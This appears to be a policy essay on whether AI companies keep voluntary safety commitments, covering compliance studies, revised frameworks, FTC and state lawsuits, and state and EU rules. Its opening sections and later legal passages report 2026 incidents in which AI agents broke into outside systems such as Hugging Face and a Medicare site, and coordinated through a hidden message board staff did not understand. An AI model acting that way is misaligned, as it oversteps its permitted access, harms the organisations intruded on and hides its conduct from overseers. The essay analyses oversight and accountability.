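The more reassuring view is that these were early failures in unusual conditions. Developers had removed safeguards that the models have when customers use them, and some tasks were nearly impossible. OpenAI later repeated part of its test with the instructions and software its products use, and found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Several models believed they were in a simulation, and two of them stopped when they realised they weren't. AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

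The more worrying view is that oversight has fallen behind what models can do. OpenAI's agents found flaws its engineers didn't know about, and worked together in a way its staff had seen but not understood. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Microsoft's 2023 statement that models weren't capable enough to evade human oversight is no longer very reassuring.

Reduced safeguards explain much of how far the models went, but not why people took so long to notice. A company that turns off a model's safeguards should watch it more closely, but OpenAI and Anthropic watched these tests less closely than some of their other work. Not all the cases came from hacking tests. The Medicare agent was looking up public spending on medicines, and the Georgia case arose when an Anthropic researcher was using Claude for a statistics project.

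People still had the power to stop these models, but they often didn't know they needed to, or decided not to. Only OpenAI's agents were clearly able to defeat the barriers around them. In the other main cases, somebody had left a connection open, by mistake or on purpose, and ordinary checks could have prevented the harm. Neither OpenAI nor AISI reported that agents resisted when staff shut them down. AISI stopped its tests an hour after an alarm, but OpenAI let its test continue after an alarm on 27 June.

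## How well have companies kept their promises?

The incidents of 2026 tested a few promises at a few companies. Researchers have also checked promises across the industry and found that most companies publish the documents they promised. The record on other promises is weaker or harder to assess, and companies have rewritten several of the most demanding ones.

### Scoring the White House commitments

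In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the phrase required. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: keeping the weights in a secure environment, limiting access to staff who need it, and running a programme to detect insider threats.

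Two of the researchers separately scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 per cent. The whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments, so a gap of a few points between two companies means little.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent (25 of the 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13 per cent.

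| Commitment | Average score | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made sound and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and passed automatically |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | Every company described what its models could do |
| Study risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government |
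| Build AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company met the part about helping citizens understand AI |
| Test models for dangers | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every danger on the list |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 23% | Ten companies scored zero |

The automatic passes for labelling flatter the overall result. Without that commitment, the average falls to 47 per cent.

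Protecting model weights is the weakest area by either of the study's figures, 23 per cent in its results and 17 per cent in its summary. The figures differ because Palantir has full marks in the results but zero in the summary. Some of the zeros are not really failures, because a few signatories hardly develop models and have few weights to protect.

The low score for testing matters most for critical infrastructure, because the list of dangers included a model's ability to control physical systems. However, a company that tested for this danger but left out any other on the list would have scored zero.

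Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 per cent on average, compared with 45 per cent for those that signed that September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74 per cent, and the other companies averaged 41 per cent. These are nearly the same comparison, since the forum's six members are all the July signatories except Inflection, which scored 37 per cent. The six are also among the largest or best-funded AI developers and have plenty of staff to write safety documents. The study can't show whether signing early, belonging to the forum or having more resources led to the higher scores.

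### What signatories said in November 2024

After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their promises to the Biden administration, and published the replies in *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Inflection said its commitments remained, Scale AI said it intended to follow through, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements about working with government or building trustworthy AI, without confirming the pledges. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The article includes no answer from the other seven.

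Only three of the 16 companies confirmed their promises when doing so might have been politically awkward. But the companies' answers were a poor guide to their records. Inflection and Nvidia both scored below average in the study by Wang and colleagues, while Anthropic, which would not comment, had the second-highest score. Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally cancelled the companies' commitments.

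### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they gave each company until February 2025 to publish a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list published soon after the deadline, shows that ten of the sixteen original signatories had published one, although xAI's was only a draft. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing suitable.

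Four more companies had joined by then. One of them, the start-up Magic, had a framework, bringing the number of companies with frameworks to 11. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 that December, after Nvidia published one. By June 2026, nearly 16 months after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, still had no framework.

Publishing a framework was only part of the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most signatories had not met every part of it. The signatories that missed parts included Meta, even though it had published a framework on time.

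The frameworks also differ in the harms they cover. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For malicious use, xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and xAI lists cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure as an example. An attack on a power grid that killed 300 people and cost $5 billion would exceed xAI's threshold but not OpenAI's.

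A lower threshold doesn't necessarily make a company safer. These definitions come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking its thresholds to decisions about releasing models. xAI could therefore determine that a model was too dangerous by the company's own standard, and no one would have a duty to withhold it.

### The AI Safety Index

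The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, has published the index since 2024. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The table shows the overall grades, the grades in two of the six areas, and each company's record on the Seoul commitments.

| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Governance and accountability | Seoul commitments |
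|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B | Signed, framework published |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | Signed, framework published |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C− | Signed, framework published |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ | Signed, framework published |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F | Signed, no framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | Not signed |
| xAI | F | D | F | Signed, framework published |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | Not signed |
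| Mistral | F | F | F | Signed, no framework |

The index measures safety practices against the reviewers' own standards, so a bad grade isn't always evidence of a broken promise. DeepSeek and Mistral both received failing grades, but only Mistral had promised in Seoul to publish a framework.

The reviewers found that even the better frameworks often lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision. Almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that some outside testing took place only after its staff were already using the model widely. It also told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. That summer, OpenAI took weeks to tell the Australian government about the intrusion into the Medicare website.

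Mistral objected that the index penalises open models. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the company's argument that customers decide how to adapt its models and can add the controls they need. This is a reasonable point about some of the safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a framework, since Meta published one while also releasing open models.

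Axios also notes that the institute has long favoured aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. The reviewers decided how to weigh the evidence themselves, and a different panel might have graded more generously. The companies' ranking is probably more reliable than their grades, at least where the gaps are large.

### What the scores can't measure

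Both the study and the index depend mainly on what companies disclose. A company that did 24 of the 30 things in the White House study but documented only half of them would score 12 points, or 40 per cent. A company that did only 15 but documented them all would score 50 per cent, and so would look better despite having done much less.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some companies may have kept promises without publishing evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. But at least one company documented each of the three measures for protecting weights, which suggests that others could disclose more without making theft easier.

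High scores can also mislead. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned two of the three points for protecting model weights because they had described relevant measures, whether or not those measures would stop a foreign intelligence service. Companies could earn a point for one action while another worked against the promise. Meta received credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms can hide abuse.

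The Future of Life Institute used news reports and other outside evidence, but it could not verify most of what companies said about themselves. When it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, one of Anthropic's Claude models had already broken into another organisation's systems and OpenAI staff had already seen agents using the hidden message board, but neither fact was public. The two companies took the top two places in the index a month later.

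### Google's pledge on weapons

Scores also depend on which version of a promise the researchers use. In 2018, Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the later targeting system. Google then published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the list on 4 February 2025.

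Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change by citing global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead its development and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Google replaced the list with a promise of appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Human Rights Watch responded that the change showed why voluntary principles can't substitute for binding law.

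Google's new promise is much harder to break. Under the old promise, an outsider could check whether Google was building a weapon, but now they would have to judge whether the oversight of that weapon was "appropriate". Google had continued to do other military work for years, so the change expanded what it could sell more than it reversed its approach.

Other companies also loosened their restrictions on military use. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November. The Future of Life Institute reports that by 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military work, although Anthropic kept its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

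### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original scaling policy, from September 2023, made "if-then" commitments. If a model's capabilities crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

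Anthropic's policy did affect what it built. In May 2025, the company applied its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, for the first time, including filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Eight days earlier, however, it had loosened part of the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to guard against theft by some sophisticated insiders. Anthropic could therefore comply fully with the revised standard and still be less secure than it had originally promised.

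On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained the decision with three problems:

- **Unclear test results.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
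- **Little government action.** Anthropic had hoped that dangerous capabilities would persuade governments to require safeguards from everyone. Washington had instead given priority to competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** It cited RAND's view that protection against the most capable state attackers isn't yet possible and will probably need help from national security agencies.

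The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds the argument that if a careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it can't commit to following the recommendations alone, though it has promised to follow them in some cases if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

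Critics replied that the earlier policy was valuable because it didn't depend on competitors. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers considered the change a broken commitment, and he asks why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep.

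GovAI's first reaction was also "rather negative", but it noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguards already in place. The new policy is stricter in some respects. It introduced the regular Risk Reports and, in some circumstances, outside review of them. It also requires a public roadmap of safety goals, although these are not firm commitments.

Anthropic says it had not yet reached the point where it would have to pause alone, so it didn't break the promise by continuing to train when it should have stopped. But people had relied on the promise to hold when stopping became expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it because it expected that to happen. Its argument about competition may be correct, but it could have made the same argument in 2023, when OpenAI and Google were already competitors.

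*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) allows this kind of revision. Companies' approaches to all eight commitments, including the promise not to develop a model whose risks they can't control, may change if the companies explain the changes publicly. Anthropic explained its changes in more detail than most companies have.

### Other frameworks that changed

In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements in response to a competitor, but only after confirming that the overall risk had really changed. It also promised to announce any adjustment and to remain more protective than the competitor. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed that OpenAI had narrowed an earlier commitment to test specially trained versions of its models, and complained that it had not drawn attention to the change.

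Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, provided for pausing development or deployment if safeguards weren't ready. In February 2025 the company said its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because society would benefit much less if only one did. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers considered the earlier commitment to pause effectively void. But Google DeepMind has widened its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company.

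Meta also both weakened and strengthened its commitments. Reviewers found that it had weakened its commitment to pause. But its April 2026 framework covers loss of control, and in it Meta promises to publish a document on how its models should behave, including whether they should accept being shut down. Meta had not published that document by June.

These companies now look for more dangers, but they have also made it easier to continue after finding one. Even after weakening their formal commitments, OpenAI shelved a model in September after it failed alignment tests, and Anthropic delayed training one by six weeks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the reviewers, was therefore too sweeping when he accused companies, in the Future of Life Institute's summary, of planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". But outsiders now have less basis for predicting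 when a company will shelve or delay a model.

Promises that depend on what competitors do are weaker when companies can't check on each other. Suppose three developers each agree to hold back a dangerous model as long as the other two do. If none can see what the others are training, each can reasonably assume that one of the others is going ahead. All three might then release their models without breaking their promises.

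### Dates, documents and checkers

The evidence is strongest for setting a deadline. Six of the ten original Seoul signatories with frameworks published them in February 2025, the month of the deadline. Over the next ten months, the total rose only from 11 to 12. A deadline seems to persuade companies that are willing but slow, but it did little to move those that missed it, perhaps because they faced no consequences.

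Promises to publish also have a better record than promises to do something in private. In the White House study, companies averaged 64 per cent for public reporting and 23 per cent for protecting model weights. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because researchers who read public documents will always find more evidence of publication than of private action. Companies also have a commercial reason to describe what their models can do. Anyone can check whether a promised document exists, as METR did with the safety frameworks.

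Nobody knows yet how much it helps to name someone to check that companies comply, because neither the 2023 commitments nor the Seoul commitments did. The researchers who scored compliance did so on their own initiative and worked mostly from public material, so they could have missed the kind of weakness in monitoring that METR suspected after reading Anthropic's unpublished risk assessment in 2026.

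Wang and colleagues add two conditions: a promise should specify what evidence would show that the company has kept it, and it should suit the company's business. A promise to "protect children" specifies no such evidence, and a promise to guard model weights doesn't suit a company that has no models. A promise that AI controlling a city's pumps will have a safety brake could meet both conditions if the supplier agreed to publish the results of a yearly test.

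## When does a voluntary promise become binding?

A voluntary promise becomes binding when a law or contract attaches a consequence to breaking it. Without one, a supplier that promises to test its safety brake every year can skip the test and face only criticism. A regulator can treat a false promise as deception, a customer can write the promise into a contract, and a legislature can require companies to publish their safety rules and follow them. By late 2026, AI developers in the United States faced pressure from all three.

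### False promises as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. This rule also covers promises a company makes voluntarily. If a supplier advertises that a person approves every pump change, but its logs show that the software often skips the approval, the FTC could sue even though no law required approval.

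Precise promises are the easiest to sue over because records can prove them false, so companies have some legal incentive to be vague. A company that openly drops a promise, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause, faces less legal risk than one that quietly stops keeping it. A first FTC case usually ends in an order rather than a fine, and the company pays penalties only if it later breaks the order.

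On 30 September 2026, a senior FTC official said the agency was investigating the whole AI industry, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* calls this the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. Two weeks later, the FTC sent both companies document demands of more than 50 pages each, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The FTC wanted records of safety incidents and safeguards. It also asked for marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. These would let the agency compare what the companies told customers with what they knew.

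On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By 4 November it had accused neither company of breaking the law. The official had also said that METR, which both companies have used to investigate incidents, would receive demands. METR's records could show whether a company told the public the same things it told its evaluator, but companies may share less with evaluators if they expect a regulator to read what they share.

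The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, used to be wary of such cases. In 2024 he opposed an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, and the agency cancelled that order after he took charge. In April 2026 he told senators that the FTC must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator", as Lima-Strong (2026) reports in *Transcript*. But in September he suggested that developers should be liable for harm done by agents they instruct, and that the FTC's power to act against companies that hide data breaches could apply to those developers, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. The two positions are compatible, because the Rytr case concerned how customers might misuse a tool, whereas OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face.

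Ferguson also said that audit trails showed agents carrying out their instructions, while OpenAI warned of agents taking "dangerous actions that no human directed". Both descriptions are partly right, because OpenAI set its agents a task but did not tell them to attack Hugging Face. Whether a human directed the action could matter under other laws. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that US hacking laws are poorly suited to agents, since the main one requires a person to access a computer intentionally. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan expects that companies will need unalterable logs of who authorised each task, what the agent had permission to do and which limits applied.

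Zweifel-Keegan also argues that the FTC can enforce the White House accord if companies fail to do what they publicly promised. That would give a "morally binding" text some legal force. The FTC could act against a company that falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor, but it would struggle to show that a company had broken a promise to "aim to" convene a board committee. When President Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

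### Promises and warnings in court

States also have their own consumer laws. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) treats the company's statements about safety as deceptive marketing. It quotes OpenAI's claim that safety is "core to our mission" and advertising that tells parents ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. The assurance to parents is probably the better evidence. Courts often find that no reasonable customer relies on general boasts, but a parent might well choose a product because its maker called it safe for children.

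In September, Florida asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued the company in October. They want financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. If a court imposed either restriction, a case about what a chatbot told its users would control how a company trains its models.

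On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked for an immediate ban on developing or deploying anything more capable than each company's best current model. The case rests on California's unfair competition law (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). The nonprofits say the companies have violated state policies that promote safe AI development, prevent public nuisances and protect computers from unauthorised access.

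This suit relies more on the companies' own warnings than on broken promises. The complaint cites executives who have said that AI could destroy civilisation, and a filing in which Anthropic said that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Warnings as well as reassurances can therefore expose a company to legal trouble. If frank warnings were regularly used as evidence against companies, their lawyers would advise them to say less, and the public would learn less about the risks.

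The nonprofits also have to show that the companies harmed them, because California lets private plaintiffs sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. That may be why they say they had to divert resources from other work, as Boston 25 News reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. It would be extraordinary for one state judge to order the ban they want, which would halt much of the world's frontier AI development before any trial. A narrower order, such as one requiring isolated test environments, would fit the documented break-ins better.

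OpenAI also faces a class action over Hugging Face under a California computer-access law. It can't escape liability by arguing that its agents caused the harm autonomously, because California bars developers from using that defence.

### Promises in contracts

Under a contract, the customer has a remedy without having to persuade a regulator to act. A water utility could replace the promise that "people stay in control" with a term that bars the agent from changing any pump setting until an operator approves the change. The supplier would have to hand over the approval logs on request, and if the utility found unapproved changes in them, it could cancel the contract and claim damages.

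The damages may be small. If the utility pays $60,000 a year and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees, the utility would bear 97 per cent of a $2 million repair to a burst main. The town's residents usually can't enforce the contract, because they didn't sign it.

Small utilities mostly have to accept a supplier's standard terms, but they could negotiate as a group. Governments can do much more, because a developer that adds a control to win a large public contract may find it cheaper to give the same control to all its customers.

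Large customers can also use this power to remove a promise. In the dispute over military use of Claude, Trump ordered every federal agency to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, according to Newswav's *OpenAI and Google workers back Anthropic in legal battle with US government*. More than 30 OpenAI and Google employees told the court that Anthropic's concerns were legitimate. A contract can also weaken a legal duty as well as create one, because California's new AI law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

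### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have turned the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul into legal duties. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for their frontier models. The framework must cover ten subjects, listed in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), including the company's danger thresholds, the security of its model weights, its use of outside assessors and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight.

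The company still chooses the thresholds and safeguards, but ignoring them becomes a violation of state law. Making a materially false or misleading statement about whether it is following its framework also becomes a violation, unless the company made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses much of the same wording as California's law but is sometimes stricter (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). For example, California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" the ten subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in early July 2026, closely follows the other two laws' definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

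| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Large frontier developers, defined in much the same way |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred | 72 hours |
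| Deadline if somebody could soon die or suffer serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Civil penalties, with a separate maximum for repeat violations |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

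Illinois made the largest addition, a requirement for independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither of the other laws requires them, and the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on auditors' access and the publication of results. The White House accord also calls for outside auditors but doesn't require companies to publish the findings. Illinois developers must send incident reports to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

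New York gives the work to a new office in its financial regulator. Large developers must register with the office, renew their registration every two years and pay the office's running costs. The office can write further rules, so New York can respond to new kinds of incident without new legislation.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. If it skipped a test that its framework required before each of four releases, and each skipped test counted as a separate violation, it could owe up to $4 million in California and $10 million in New York. That might still cost less than delaying a release. In California, only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties, and New York's law creates no private right to sue.

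The definition of an incident is the bigger weakness. In California and New York, a "critical safety incident" mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. A catastrophe means a single incident of certain kinds, such as an unsupervised cyberattack by a model, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

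None of 2026's known break-ins clearly meets this definition. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face and copied private data, but nobody was hurt, and OpenAI found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people. The company took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion, far longer than the 72 hours New York allows, but that deadline might not apply to such an intrusion. It also might not apply if an agent got into a water utility's control room and left without touching anything. Legislators could fix this by adding unauthorised access to other organisations' systems to the definition.

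**Companies can still revise their frameworks, including by dropping rules.** California and New York require a developer to publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. These laws make it harder to break a rule quietly.

SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage these risks from retaliation for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These protections may expose more violations than the penalties do, since the attorney general can't act on a skipped test that nobody outside the company knows about.

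The law barely addresses whether people can stop a model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required shutdown mechanisms, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes that SB 53 left out this requirement. New York's law doesn't include it either.

### Europe's rules for infrastructure

The EU's AI Act deals with critical infrastructure more directly. As adopted in 2024, it classifies an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Such a system must have risk management, logging, testing for accuracy and robustness, and a design that lets people oversee it. A supplier that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover,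 whichever is higher.

The Act doesn't always make clear what counts as a safety component. Its definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which would probably cover AI that sets the pressure in a city's water mains. But the explanatory text at the start of the Act describes safety components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function, such as water-pressure monitoring. A supplier could therefore argue that AI that only schedules pumps to save electricity isn't a safety component. AI used solely for cybersecurity doesn't count as one.

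If a safety brake uses AI, it could itself be a high-risk system. A float switch with no software isn't covered, which gives utilities another reason to prefer one.

The EU planned to apply these rules from 2 August 2026, but this year's amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless the maker significantly changes their design, although those meant for public authorities must eventually comply. A supplier could therefore sell thousands of pump controllers before the deadline and keep them exempt for years by making no significant design changes.

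Europe has moved faster with its rules for general-purpose models. In August the European Commission gained powers to enforce them, and it has asked all the major AI companies what safety measures they have in place, according to The Straits Times. A voluntary promise can also acquire legal weight under these rules. Signing the EU's 2025 code of practice is optional, but developers that sign can use it to show that they meet legal duties that apply whether or not they sign. Meta refused to sign, so it has to prove its compliance another way.

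### Washington's demand and the bills in Congress

The federal government has not passed a comparable law, but on 9 October Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies they must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It warned that it would not tolerate delay, The Straits Times reports in *Microsoft CEO Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI*.

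The demand is broader than the state laws because it isn't limited to deaths and catastrophes. It is also much less precise, since the statement didn't define an incident or specify any consequences, and a task force can't create a legal duty by announcing one. The demand still carries some weight because Ferguson, who helps lead the task force, also runs the FTC, which can sue. A company that hid a break-in after 9 October would find it hard to convince the FTC that it hadn't known disclosure was expected.

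In Congress, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would let the government block a dangerous model but, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards for developers to meet.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model.
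- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Developers would be liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. Most of it would start only after 18 months.

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. That would give someone outside the company a veto, which no developer's internal process routinely provides. None would override stricter state laws. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would avoid the problem Ohm identified, because a victim wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended the break-in.

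Democrats won control of Congress in November, which improves the chances of a vote. But Trump has opposed legislation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technical progress had made the ideas in an earlier House report on AI obsolete. A law that names particular tests could also become obsolete, which is an argument for a regulator that can update its rules.

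### The dispute over self-regulation

Trump favours leaving companies to police themselves partly because, he says, frontier models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to examine them. He also says he has seen "tremendous self-policing" and worries about falling behind China. Complexity does make outside scrutiny difficult, but it supports self-regulation less than he suggests. METR, an outside group, has examined internal evidence at several developers, and OpenAI's own staff did not understand what their agents were doing until after the attack on Hugging Face.

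Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster" on the day of the accord, as quoted by Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site. Representative Yvette Clarke of New York objected that companies make and break their promises behind closed doors. The record supports their doubts about enforcement more than their doubts about motive. Some companies have held back models at real cost, but those that missed the Seoul deadline faced no penalty, and Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause because competitors hadn't made the same one. A law that bound every developer at once could solve that last problem.

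Several executives now want such a law. Brad Smith has called for mandatory incident reports, a duty to inform victims and evaluation by independent government bodies, according to ITPro. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

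David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The concern is reasonable, since compliance has fixed costs. If audits and evaluators cost $5 million a year, that is 1 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million but 0.01 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. Ferguson has also cautioned against listening only to established companies about how they want the government to regulate them.

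But the charge fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. A waiting period before using a much stronger model would mainly slow the companies that have one, including his own. The revenue threshold in the state laws also spares most start-ups. Licensing carries a greater risk of capture, because a regulator that approves only two or three developers protects them from competition.

That would be bad for safety too. Nadella advises companies not to rely on a single model for critical decisions, and a utility can follow that advice only if it has several independent developers to choose from. If most utilities had to use the same approved model, one flaw could affect all of them at once. Congress could reduce this risk by basing the strictest duties on a model's measured capabilities instead of its maker's size. It could also have people with no stake in the leading companies write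 the tests.
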